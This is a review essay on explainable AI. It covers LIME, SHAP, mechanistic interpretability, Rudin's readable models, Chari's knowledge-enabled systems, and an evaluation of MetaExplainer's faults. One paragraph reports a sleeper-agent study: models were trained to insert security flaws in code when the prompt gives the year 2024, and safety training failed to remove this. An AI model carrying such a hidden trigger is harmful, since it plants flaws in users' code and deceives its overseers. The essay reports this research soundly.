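LIME, another widely used method, builds a simple model that imitates a complex model near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the complex model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. It limits the number of features so that a person can understand the explanation. In the paper's example, a doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards a prediction of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

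Ribeiro and colleagues remark that the number of features could depend on how much the user can handle, though they kept it constant in their own work. They also admit that if the black box behaves in a complicated way even near the case being explained, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. The program can at least measure how well the linear model fits and display the result.

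Different explanation methods can give different accounts of the same model, so users need a way to choose between them. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation alone. They read off the effect of each feature, added the effects up, and compared the totals with the model's outputs on new cases. Across 13 real datasets, where features tend to be related, SHAP did best. On artificial data with unrelated features, it did slightly worse than a simpler method that plots the average prediction for each value of a feature.

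The researchers also deliberately damaged some explanations to test whether existing quality measures would detect the damage. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on few features scored the damaged versions above the originals. A short list of features is easier to read, but its length is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

### Looking for the computation itself

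SHAP and LIME indicate which inputs mattered but not what the network did with them. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations behind a model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets two criteria for it. Researchers must examine the model's internal parts and establish cause and effect by intervening, for example by switching a component off and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

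The survey describes an experiment that shows why examining outputs alone may not be enough. Researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Later work found that a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but this did not remove the behaviour either. Barez and colleagues count such classifiers as mechanistic only when researchers also test the pattern by intervening.

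Single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things, which has long made networks hard to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activity into distinct features. By mid-2024 they were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

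Two of the best-known teams have since given up complete understanding as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that their group at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that investigators increasingly need to find out why a model misbehaved.

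Others have become more hopeful about interpreting neural networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled networks. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image model that supplied much of that evidence were easy to interpret. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of them are easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, calls the idea a working hypothesis. It is disputed, as the title of The Information's article *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* indicates.

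Even a fully successful technical account would need a lot of translation for users. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. A finding that two layers of a network interact does not help with that. Barez and colleagues add that researchers often accept a mechanistic account because it seems intuitively right, without testing it rigorously.

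### Faithful without being plausible, and the reverse

Accepting an account because it seems right confuses plausibility with faithfulness to what the model did, and either can occur without the other.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a faithful explanation that nobody would find plausible as a reason. They trained a program to sort online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation was valuable because its absurdity revealed that the program had learned a quirk of the dataset and would probably fail elsewhere.

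The opposite case, a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how the model works, is more dangerous because nothing seems wrong. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2018 study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. Lipton describes a game-playing system with a second model that puts its strategy into words. The developers trained the second model to reproduce what human players had said about their own moves, so it learned to produce the explanations a player would give, whether or not the system had chosen its moves for those reasons.

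An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be unfaithful. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) imagines a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the American datasets Rudin examined. An explanation could therefore match most of the predictions with the rule that black people will be arrested again, but it would misrepresent how the model calculates them, because the model never uses race.

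Selbæk and Hammer's test has the same limit because it measures agreement between outputs. An explanation could still pass if it attributes the output to the wrong one of two closely related features. Finding out which feature the model uses requires changing one while holding the other fixed, or examining the computation directly.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand instead of using black boxes and trying to explain them afterwards. One such model predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest only for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three.

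A program called CORELS derived this list from data by minimising the sum

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developers choose λ (lambda), the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a new rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to be added. On data from Broward County in Florida, the rule list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use for bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

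Rudin says it is a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. The kidney model's diagnosis codes fit that description. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, performance varied by at most 1% between algorithms. The team gained more from being able to read the results, which helped them find mistakes in the data.

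Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". A perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, and then nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users do not know whether their case is one of them. Other explanations leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps of where an image classifier was "looking" in a photograph, one meant to show why it might contain a Siberian husky and the other why it might contain a flute.

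Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey, puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the black box, and predicts that under such a rule black boxes would rarely, if ever, make high-stakes decisions.

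An explanation can leave out most of a model and still be true. In the invented example, the statement that hypertension raised the expected output from 10% to 18% is correct, although nobody could rebuild the model from it. Rudin has shown that explanations must be incomplete, but not that they must be wrong. The objection to a stand-in that is right nine times out of ten is stronger, because a doctor with one patient cannot tell whether it is right for that patient. Stating the error rate is honest but does not remove that uncertainty.

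The claim about accuracy is better supported, though not in every case. The Florida and New York examples support it for structured data. Lipton cites a case in which linear models could approach a neural network's performance only by using heavily engineered features, which meant they were no longer decomposable. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains for images. No list of rules could do what a language model does. Readable models can also take considerable computing time and expertise to build. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power merely to win doctors' trust, since the longer-term aim is better health care.

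Hatherley and colleagues reply that approximate explanations can help even if they do not reproduce a model's reasoning. They cite a study in which radiologists working with AI were more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they saw highlighted regions as well as the system's output, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. In another study, explanations made people better at predicting how a model would respond to changed inputs. Hatherley and colleagues add that human experts' explanations often fail to match how they reached their judgements, and we rely on those explanations anyway. That comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because a patient can question a doctor, ask for a second opinion and hold the doctor responsible. The experimental results are a better defence of approximate explanations, and they justify testing each explanation on the task it is for.

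Rudin's proposed burden of proof seems reasonable for a tool like the kidney model. The developers had already tried logistic regression, so reporting that model's accuracy beside the network's would take almost no extra work. A readable model would also let the doctor see at once that laboratory values were not used in the score. But it would not supply the patient's A1C, explain the disease or recommend a treatment.

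### What user-centred accounts need from technical ones

| | Technical accounts | User-centred accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model's parameters, the contributions of its inputs, or its internal computations | A user's question, which may concern the model, the patient or the medical evidence |
| Test of success | The account matches what the model does, including when someone changes its inputs or internal parts | The intended user can understand, judge or act correctly |
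| Audience | Mainly developers, researchers and auditors | A particular kind of user, such as a doctor, patient or administrator |
| Typical failure | True, but no help with the question | Convincing, but false |

Asking users about an explanation cannot establish that it is true, as the false paragraph about blood pressure showed. Users are also unlikely to ask about unexpected influences. A reader of the posts about religion would hardly think to ask whether the word "Posting" had determined the result. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues for letting language models explain themselves in conversation, but it concedes that direct inspection may be better if the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive.

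The simplest way to check whether hypertension affected the network's score is to delete it from the record and run the network again, but a single deletion can mislead. A model might give a risk of 30% to anyone with hypertension or heart disease and 10% to people with neither. For a patient who has both, deleting either condition alone leaves the score at 30%, so an engineer who tried only these two changes would conclude that neither condition mattered. Deleting both lowers the score to 10%. The Shapley formula accounts for all these combinations and, if the starting point is a patient with neither condition, attributes 10 percentage points of the risk to each condition.

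## Explainable knowledge-enabled systems

When attributions cannot answer the doctor's questions, the answers have to come from patient records, guidelines and medical literature. In *Foundations*, Chari and colleagues proposed building what they called explainable knowledge-enabled systems, which hold such knowledge from the start and use it in their explanations.

### The definition and its seven properties

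The definition has four requirements. The system must represent the knowledge of its field, so a kidney tool would need medical guidelines as well as a trained network. It must be able to take in the user's context, and it must be interpretable. It must also have explanation facilities, which produce and display explanations that are comprehensible to the user, take account of context and include provenance.

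The definition ends with what the explanations are about: "the mechanistic functioning of the AI system and the knowledge used". Oddly, this omits the particular decision, which Chari and colleagues include in their definition of an explanation. If the definition is taken literally, a kidney tool could qualify by explaining how its network works and which guidelines it holds, without explaining why this patient scored 66.35%. They surely meant people to read the two definitions together.

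Chari and colleagues based the definition on seven desirable properties that they drew from older systems. The first is modularity. If the kidney tool keeps the risk model, the patient's file and the guidelines in separate modules, it can send a question about A1C to the file. The second is interpretability, which means the system can explain its own steps. The third is support for provenance, and the fourth is adapting to the user's needs and requests.

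The fifth property is having explanation facilities, which Chari and colleagues want developers to design early because a system that never recorded its sources cannot report them later. The sixth is a knowledge store, which holds the facts of the field, a model of what the user knows, and the pieces from which the system assembles explanations. The system may use another system's store. The seventh is support for compliance checks, which means the system contains enough of its field's standards to test whether it is following them. For example, the kidney tool might check its treatment advice against the current diabetes guideline.

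Modularity and compliance checks do not appear in the definition, so a system could satisfy it with only five of the seven.

### Eleven systems from MYCIN to COGLE

Chari and colleagues scored eleven systems on these properties, including four familiar ones: MYCIN, its successor NEOMYCIN, LIME, and ICEE, the component that explained the laptop purchase in CALO.

Most of the other systems reasoned with explicit rules or links. CLASSIC, a language for defining concepts, stored a description of every kind of inference it could make and assembled explanations from these. The Explainable Expert System advised people on improving computer programs. Disciple-LTA helped military intelligence analysts break a question into smaller ones, attach evidence to each and combine the answers. A policy-reasoning system from MIT checked records against rules, including parts of Massachusetts' disability discrimination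 law, and had a "Why?" button that revealed its reasoning one layer at a time. ReDrugs searched links between drugs, proteins and diseases for new uses of existing drugs, and weighted each link by the strength of its evidence. COGLE, which was still under development, was meant to explain the behaviour of an autonomous drone.

Inference Web (2004) explained answers that programs had worked out from information on the web. It kept a repository of facts about the sources, shortened logical proofs into readable explanations, and let users ask follow-up questions.

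| System | Knowledge store | Interpretable | Explanation facilities | Modular | Adaptive | Provenance | Compliance checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN (1977) | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | ✓ |
| NEOMYCIN (1982) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| CLASSIC (1989) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Explainable Expert System (1991) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Inference Web (2004) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
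| Disciple-LTA (2005) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| ICEE (2007) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Automated policy reasoning (2009) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| LIME (2016) | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| ReDrugs (2017) | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| COGLE (2017) | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |

The three systems that meet every criterion date from 2004 to 2007. Chari and colleagues conclude that researchers took explanation most seriously from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s, and that developers later settled for models that were interpretable or recorded their sources. They add that a larger systematic review by Nunes and Jannach reached a similar conclusion.

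The table is weak evidence for that decline. Chari and colleagues do not state their criteria for a tick, and some entries seem inconsistent with their own descriptions of the systems. MYCIN has no tick for explanation facilities, although it was famous for its WHY and HOW commands. The Explainable Expert System revised its goals in dialogue with the user but does not count as adaptive. Inference Web counts as adaptive, even though Chari and colleagues write that it "did not include a context-specific component". It could store a model of the user and tailor explanations accordingly, but if that is why it counts, "adaptive" means something weaker than the definition's requirement for context.

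All ticks also count equally. MYCIN, a medical adviser, and LIME, a method for explaining other people's models, have three each, although LIME has no obvious need for a store of medical facts. The scorers were not independent of the systems they scored either. Deborah McGuinness, one of the chapter's four authors, helped to build CLASSIC, Inference Web, ICEE and ReDrugs, two of which have perfect scores.

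### Nine types of explanation

A system with all seven properties still has to work out what kind of answer a question needs. In *Directions*, Chari and colleagues sorted explanations into nine types, each with a typical question from a healthcare provider. The table below applies those questions to the kidney score.

| Type | A question about the kidney score | What the answer draws on |
|---|---|---|
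| Case-based | Which earlier patients were like this one, and what happened to them? | Similar past cases |
| Contextual | What else about this patient's situation matters here? | Information beyond the model's inputs and output |
| Contrastive | Why is this patient "High Risk" when the last one was not? | Facts behind this result, and facts that would have led to the other |
| Counterfactual | What would the score be without heart disease in the record? | The output for changed inputs |
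| Everyday | Why does it make sense to watch the kidneys of someone with diabetes? | General knowledge the user already has |
| Scientific | Which studies link diabetes to kidney damage? | Research findings and known mechanisms |
| Simulation-based | What would happen to the kidneys if the patient started this drug? | A working imitation of the process |
| Statistical | What percentage of patients with this score develop the disease? | Data on how often the outcome occurs |
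| Trace-based | What steps led from the record to 66.35%? | A record of the system's own steps |

The list separates contrastive from counterfactual questions, which Páez criticised AI researchers for confusing. SHAP covers little of the list, since attributions don't help answer the everyday, scientific or statistical questions.

The types overlap because some describe the form of a question and others describe the source of the evidence. A doctor who asks why the guideline prefers one drug to another wants a contrastive explanation, but the best answer may cite a clinical trial, which makes it a scientific explanation as well. Chari and colleagues accept this overlap and call for hybrid explanations. They also admit that they ignored how difficult each type is to build. Everyday explanations, for instance, need common-sense knowledge that was hard to collect and use.

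### Turning a type into a rule

A developer can read a table of types, but a program needs something more exact. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation Ontology*, wrote the nine types in OWL, a standard language for ontologies. Their ontology links each explanation to the question it addresses, the user who asked, the system's recommendation, the knowledge behind it and the AI method that produced it. Each type then has a condition, stated in terms of these links. For contextual explanations the condition amounts to this:

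Contextual(x) ⇔ ∃r [Recommendation(r) ∧ basedOn(x, r)] ∧ ∃k ∃y [ContextualKnowledge(k) ∧ basedOn(x, k) ∧ relatesTo(k, y) ∧ (Situation(y) ∨ Record(y))]

The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". In words, x is a contextual explanation exactly when it is based on a recommendation and on some contextual knowledge about a situation or a record.

Suppose a developer stores an explanation that is based on the score of 66.35% and the patient's A1C result. The developer has marked the A1C result as contextual knowledge and linked it to the patient's record. A reasoner, a program that draws conclusions from an ontology, finds that the explanation meets both parts of the condition and automatically classifies it as contextual.

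Definitions of contextual knowledge differ. In *Directions*, Chari and colleagues describe contextual explanations as referring to information outside the explicit inputs that "affected the computation". The ontology file, published by Das, Gruen and colleagues (2022) as *Explanation Ontology*, distinguishes contextual knowledge from the information an AI task uses to produce its output. The kidney model was not given an A1C result, so the A1C counts as contextual knowledge under the second definition but not the first. The second definition is more useful to a doctor, who wants the A1C whether or not the model used it.

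The reasoner also checks only that the right links exist. If the developer marked the patient's shoe size as contextual knowledge, an explanation that mentioned it would pass. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, Chari's doctoral thesis (2024), describes a later version of the ontology in which the reasoner infers more of the context itself. It correctly treats cauliflower being in season as context for recommending spiced cauliflower soup. But it also classifies the answer to "Which questionnaires have the highest number of most representative patients?" as a contextual explanation, because it treats the questionnaires as part of the patients' environment. Chari concedes that this classification is "less obvious".

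The ontology is a planning aid for developers. They can query it for methods that generate a trace-based explanation, for example, and it returns knowledge-based systems and decision trees. Chari and colleagues tested it with only a few such queries, which they wrote themselves. They had better evidence that people need several types of explanation. They interviewed three diabetes specialists, built a prototype, and watched clinicians use it on a complex case. More than half of the explanations the clinicians needed were everyday or contextual.

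Version 2.0 added six explanation types from a 2021 survey by Zhou and colleagues, for a total of fifteen. Data explanations describe the data and how the system used it, and rationale explanations give the reasons for a decision in plain terms. Fairness explanations cover the steps taken against bias, and safety and performance explanations cover the steps taken to make the system reliable. Impact explanations describe the consequences for people, and responsibility explanations identify whom to contact for a human review. Das and colleagues trace several of these types to draft guidance from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, which may be why they suit people affected by a decision.

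The hospital administrator's question about bias finally has its own type, the fairness explanation, but the condition for it is disappointing. As Chari words it, a fairness explanation needs a dataset and a recommendation with a statement of its consequences. Neither has to include the comparison between groups of patients that the administrator asked for.

### MetaExplainer, step by step

In *MetaExplainer*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses the ontology to write explanations. They tested it on a well-known dataset of 768 Pima women from the American Southwest, with eight measurements each, including glucose, blood pressure and body mass index (BMI). They used the system to explain a logistic regression that predicts diabetes.

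The first step translates the user's question into a form a program can process. Suppose a user asks how the model justified its prediction of diabetes for a 45-year-old woman with a BMI of 27 and a diabetes family history score of 0.2. A language model picks the explanation type, here rationale, and rewrites the question as a logical expression containing the age, sex, BMI and family history. To train the language model, the group had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 279 questions with translations, checked them, and fine-tuned Llama 3 on most of them.

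In the second step, the program looks up in the ontology which explanation method suits the type, then runs it. It uses SHAP for contrastive questions, RuleXAI, which produces if-then rules, for rationale questions, and other methods that find similar cases or alter the inputs. In the third step, the program gives the results and the ontology's definition of the type to a language model, which uses them to write the answer. This approach is called retrieval-augmented generation.

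| Step | Measure | Result | In the abstract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the question | F1, logical expression | 59.06% | Yes |
| | F1, action requested | 57.48% | No |
| | F1, likelihood mentioned | 81.46% | No |
| Run an explainer | Faithfulness of feature attributions | 0.71 | Yes, as 70% |
| | Monotonicity of feature attributions | 0.095 | No |
| | Fidelity of rules | 0.31 | No |
| | Average conditions per rule | 2.39 | No |
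| | Diversity of example cases | 340.96 | No |
| | Non-representativeness of example cases | 0.026 | No |
| Write the answer | Use of the retrieved results | 67% | Yes |
| | Relevance to the question | 66% | No |
| | Faithfulness to the retrieved results | 25% | No |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the output was right) and recall (how much of the right content appeared in the output). For the logical expression, precision was 55.91% and recall was 62.58%, giving an F1 of 59.06%. Llama 3 identified the correct explanation type for only about half of the 53 test questions, and for none of the five contrastive ones. This is a serious gap if Miller is right that people's why-questions are usually contrastive. In Chari's thesis, which describes the same system, 58 of the 279 translations by Llama 3 were unusable.

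The second step did better with attributions than with rules. A faithfulness of 0.71 means that the features SHAP ranked as important mostly did matter to the model. The monotonicity of 0.095, which Chari calls "worrying", means that the order of the attributions had almost no relation to the order of the features' estimated effects. Fidelity measures how well the rules reproduce the model's behaviour, with 1 as perfect, so 0.31 is poor, although Chari considers it in line with average rule-based methods. The model was a logistic regression with eight inputs, so a list of its weights would have described it exactly.

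The 25% faithfulness score in the last row is the share of statements in the final text that the retrieved results support, as judged by another language model. Elsewhere in this field, faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model. The score was 7% on an earlier, smaller set of answers. Chari takes the low score to mean that answers could cover more of the retrieved material, but a short answer with three statements, all supported, would score 100%. More probably, the texts contained many statements that the judge could not find in the results, although it may have struggled with tables converted to prose.

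None of this is apparent from the abstract, which reports "high performance across all stages". For the third step, the abstract gives the highest of the three measures but omits the lowest.

### Explanations that contradict the prediction

An example in the appendix to Chari and colleagues' paper suggests what the low scores look like in practice. The question concerns a prediction of diabetes for a 55-year-old man with a BMI of 18. MetaExplainer gives two rules in response. If BMI is at most 32.25, the label is 0, meaning no diabetes, and if BMI is above 37.05, the label is 1. The man falls under the first rule, so the explanation supports the opposite of the prediction it was meant to explain. The response also mentions that no record fully matches the man's description, but no record could, because the dataset contains only women.

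The explanation for the 45-year-old woman in Chari's thesis is no better. RuleXAI produced eight rules for her case. Her BMI and family history each trigger a rule for "no diabetes", and no rule for diabetes applies to the details given in the question. Under the glucose rules, a value between 123.5 and 168.5 indicates diabetes but a higher one indicates its absence, which is medically backwards because high glucose is the mark of the disease. The model also cannot work this way, because in a logistic regression on these measurements, the predicted risk can only rise steadily or fall steadily as glucose increases.

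The questions are probably part of the problem. GPT-3.5 wrote them by combining plausible values, so the prediction model may never have predicted diabetes for these people. None of the three steps, as described, includes a check that it did. Van Fraassen's theory requires the topic of a why-question to be true, and a program could enforce this by running the model before explaining its output.

The last step introduces new mistakes. In another of Chari's examples, the text reads "the average age in the dataset is 7.9 years", although nobody in the dataset is younger than 21.

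### What twenty users made of it

Chari and colleagues recruited 20 students and researchers who worked with AI, and asked each to rate 15 questions with their explanations. The paper counts everyone who chose "neutral" or better as satisfied. Even so, only a third were confident in the system, and only a third liked using it for decisions. About half thought it could do the task better than a novice. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which 20 responses could not produce, so perhaps only 15 people answered this questionnaire.

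The paper's overall figure of 67% satisfied is the average of nine items, five of which measure curiosity. On one of these five, "I want to know more about what the AI did", 93% agreed or were neutral. That could be praise, but people would also answer this way if the explanation had failed to inform them. The four items that don't measure curiosity average 48%.

Single explanations did better. Between 90% and 95% of responses were neutral or positive, depending on the type of explanation, and explanations about the data did best. Ratings for completeness ranged from 3.14 to 3.88 on a five-point scale. No doctors or patients took part, and the participants rated the explanations without having to use them to make a decision. They also had no obvious way to tell if an explanation was false.

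The group ran its experiments between April and June 2024, and language models have improved a lot since. A current model would probably parse the questions far better and misread fewer tables, but it could not fix rules that misdescribe the model being explained. It also would not supply the two stages that the group planned and then dropped. Those stages would have chosen explanation types to suit the user and saved the user's feedback. Without them or a method for contextual explanations, MetaExplainer lacks the mechanism for taking in the user's context that the 2020 definition requires.

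### Can a stand-in make a system interpretable?

RuleXAI's rules act as a proxy for the model. In *Foundations*, Chari and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that designers consider adding a simplified proxy, such as a linear model, if a system's models are not interpretable. By that standard, adding LIME to the kidney network would be enough for the network to count as interpretable.

This is too lenient because it sets no minimum for how well the stand-in must match the model. Rules with a fidelity of 0.31 would qualify. It would be reasonable to require designers to measure the match on cases like the user's and show it beside the explanation.

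An accurate stand-in is enough for some types of explanation but not others. A simple model that gave the same score as the kidney network for every possible patient could answer any counterfactual question about the score, because such a question concerns only the output. It could not provide a trace-based explanation, since it might reach 66.35% by different steps from the network's. Chari and colleagues wanted interpretability partly so that systems could give trace-based explanations, and for these the designer needs either a readable model or a record of the real computation.

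### Language models with document retrieval

Suppose a hospital gives a current language model access to the diabetes guidelines and a patient's file, and has it estimate the patient's risk of kidney disease and explain the estimate in conversation. This assistant is far more capable than any of the eleven systems in the table, and it easily meets some of the definition's requirements. The guidelines serve as a knowledge store, since Chari and colleagues prefer knowledge graphs but do not require them. The conversation and the patient's file supply context. For explanation facilities, the doctor can ask anything and get a readable reply.

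Provenance is harder because the assistant can cite the guideline passage it retrieved, but the citation only tells the doctor where the passage came from, not whether the estimate is based on it. The model might have produced the estimate from patterns learned in training and found a suitable passage afterwards. MetaExplainer's 25% figure, though dated, shows that text written from retrieved material can depart from it.

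The assistant does not satisfy the definition by itself, however good its answers are, because it is not interpretable. Nobody can follow how a large language model arrives at an estimate, and its explanation of its reasoning is just more text generated by the same model. A linear model might approximate the assistant's risk estimates for patients with a fixed list of diagnoses, but not its replies to whatever a doctor types.

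It could still be part of a system that does. MetaExplainer divides the work sensibly, despite its poor results. A separate risk model, preferably a readable one, would calculate the score and record its steps. The language model would interpret the doctor's question, fetch the A1C and the relevant guideline, and write the answer. Ordinary software could then check the answer against the recorded steps and the data before the doctor saw it. Even a crude check would have caught the average age of 7.9 years.

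## Comprehensible explanations

A doctor or patient may not understand an explanation even if a program has checked every figure in it. Researchers call an explanation comprehensible for four reasons: its words are familiar, it is short, its readers feel they understand it, or they can do a task correctly after reading it.

### Four things called comprehensibility

Chari and colleagues write mainly about wording and length. They want explanations to use terms the user already knows, make definitions available for any other terms, and leave out whatever the user does not need.

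This is good advice, but an explanation can follow it and still fail. A patient who reads "Your kidney risk is 66%" will know every word, yet may think that the kidneys have lost 66% of their function. A doctor who reads the short sentence "High blood pressure raised the score" still cannot tell whether the score would be high without it. Length can also be harmless, since a kidney specialist may easily follow a page of physiology that the patient could not understand.

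Researchers can easily measure whether people feel they understand an explanation by asking them. But a doctor who believed the false paragraph about blood pressure would feel the same understanding as one who believed a true explanation.

Someone can test what readers are able to do with an explanation by marking their answers. A patient who has understood the 66% can say whether it describes damage that has already happened. A doctor who has understood the score can answer the kind of what-if questions that Páez and Kim recommend.

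Such tests can also give misleading results. A specialist may answer correctly from medical knowledge without learning anything from the explanation, and a patient who understands it may make an arithmetic error. Testers can reduce the first problem by comparing people who have the explanation with people who don't, and the second by asking several questions. Without such tests, they cannot identify readers who are confident but wrong.

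The other three measures still help designers find out why an explanation fails. If patients answer badly, the designer can check whether they knew the words and reached the end. Feelings matter too, because a patient who feels lost may give up before learning anything.

### Predicting a model and applying a rule

Most tests of this kind measure simulatability, which here means how well people can predict a model's output. Hong and Roth (2026) distinguish two versions in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output for that input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the input, the output and the explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input.

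Forward simulation can be too easy, because many explanations reveal the model's output. A list of reasons why a patient is at high risk leaves little doubt about the label. LIME even displays a predicted probability, as Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. If a model is usually right, people can also predict its output by working out the correct answer themselves, so Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong.

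To isolate the explanation's contribution, testers subtract the accuracy people reach without it:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

A gain of five percentage points means more if people were already right 90% of the time than if they were right half the time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

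normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

A value of 1 means the explanation removed every mistake, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it misled people.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues proposed another measure in 2018, for rules learned from data by a program. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reproduces their definition. The comprehensibility C(S, P) of a rule P for a population S is the average accuracy with which people from S, after studying P briefly, classify new cases without looking at it again. Muggleton and colleagues also defined inspection time, T(S, P), as the average time people spend studying the rule. Two rules might both score 0.9 with nurses, even if one takes a minute to study and the other takes ten.

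In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie described "ultra-strong" machine learning, in which a program teaches people what it has learned and they then do better than people who studied only the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Muggleton's group with the first experimental demonstration. Participants could not reliably work out a rule from examples, but they could apply it to new cases after reading the program's version.

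Later results were mixed. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that explanations both helped and harmed people who were learning a game, and that people understood more when simpler concepts came first. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that explanations written by language models are not yet good enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a method for choosing which example to examine next.

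Muggleton's measure tests how well people can apply a rule, whereas simulatability is how well they can predict the model's output. The two are nearly the same if the model is itself a short rule, like Rudin's list for predicting arrests. But if the rule only approximates a black box, people can apply it perfectly and still predict the black box badly. That could easily happen with the rules in MetaExplainer, which had a fidelity of 0.31. Muggleton's measure also requires people to work from memory, which suits a classroom better than a clinic, where the explanation can stay on the screen.

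### A test with ten changed cases

A simple hypothetical tool labels patients "High Risk" if they have heart disease, or if they have high blood pressure and are at least 55. Everyone else is "Low Risk". Three nurses see the record of a 60-year-old man with high blood pressure and obesity but no heart disease. The tool labels him "High Risk". The nurses then predict the label for ten altered versions of his record.

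Nurse A gets no explanation and assumes that the label will never change. Nurse B reads a true explanation, that the man is at high risk because he has high blood pressure and is at least 55, and expects "Low Risk" if either fact changes. Nurse C reads a fluent but false paragraph about how obesity strains the kidneys, and expects "Low Risk" only if the man is no longer obese.

| Change to the record | Tool's label | Nurse A (no explanation) | Nurse B (true) | Nurse C (false) |
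|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high blood pressure | Low | High ✗ | Low ✓ | High ✗ |
| Aged 40 | Low | High ✗ | Low ✓ | High ✗ |
| No obesity | High | High ✓ | High ✓ | Low ✗ |
| Female | High | High ✓ | High ✓ | High ✓ |
| Heart disease added | High | High ✓ | High ✓ | High ✓ |
| No high blood pressure, heart disease added | High | High ✓ | Low ✗ | High ✓ |
| Aged 40, heart disease added | High | High ✓ | Low ✗ | High ✓ |
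| Aged 40, no high blood pressure | Low | High ✗ | Low ✓ | High ✗ |
| Female, no high blood pressure | Low | High ✗ | Low ✓ | High ✗ |
| Female, aged 40 | Low | High ✗ | Low ✓ | High ✗ |
| **Correct** | | **5** | **8** | **4** |

Compared with nurse A, the true explanation has a normalised gain of (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, and the false one has a gain of −0.2. Nurse B's two mistakes also show what the true explanation left out. If it had said that heart disease alone is enough for "High Risk", nurse B could have got all ten right. Asking nurse B about satisfaction would probably not have revealed the gap, because nurse B had no reason to suspect one.

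The result depends heavily on the choice of cases. On the five where the label stays "High Risk", nurse A scores five and nurse B only three, so a careless tester who used only those cases could conclude that the true explanation did harm. Ten cases is also a very small sample, because one lucky guess raises a score by ten percentage points.

### Experiments with apartment prices

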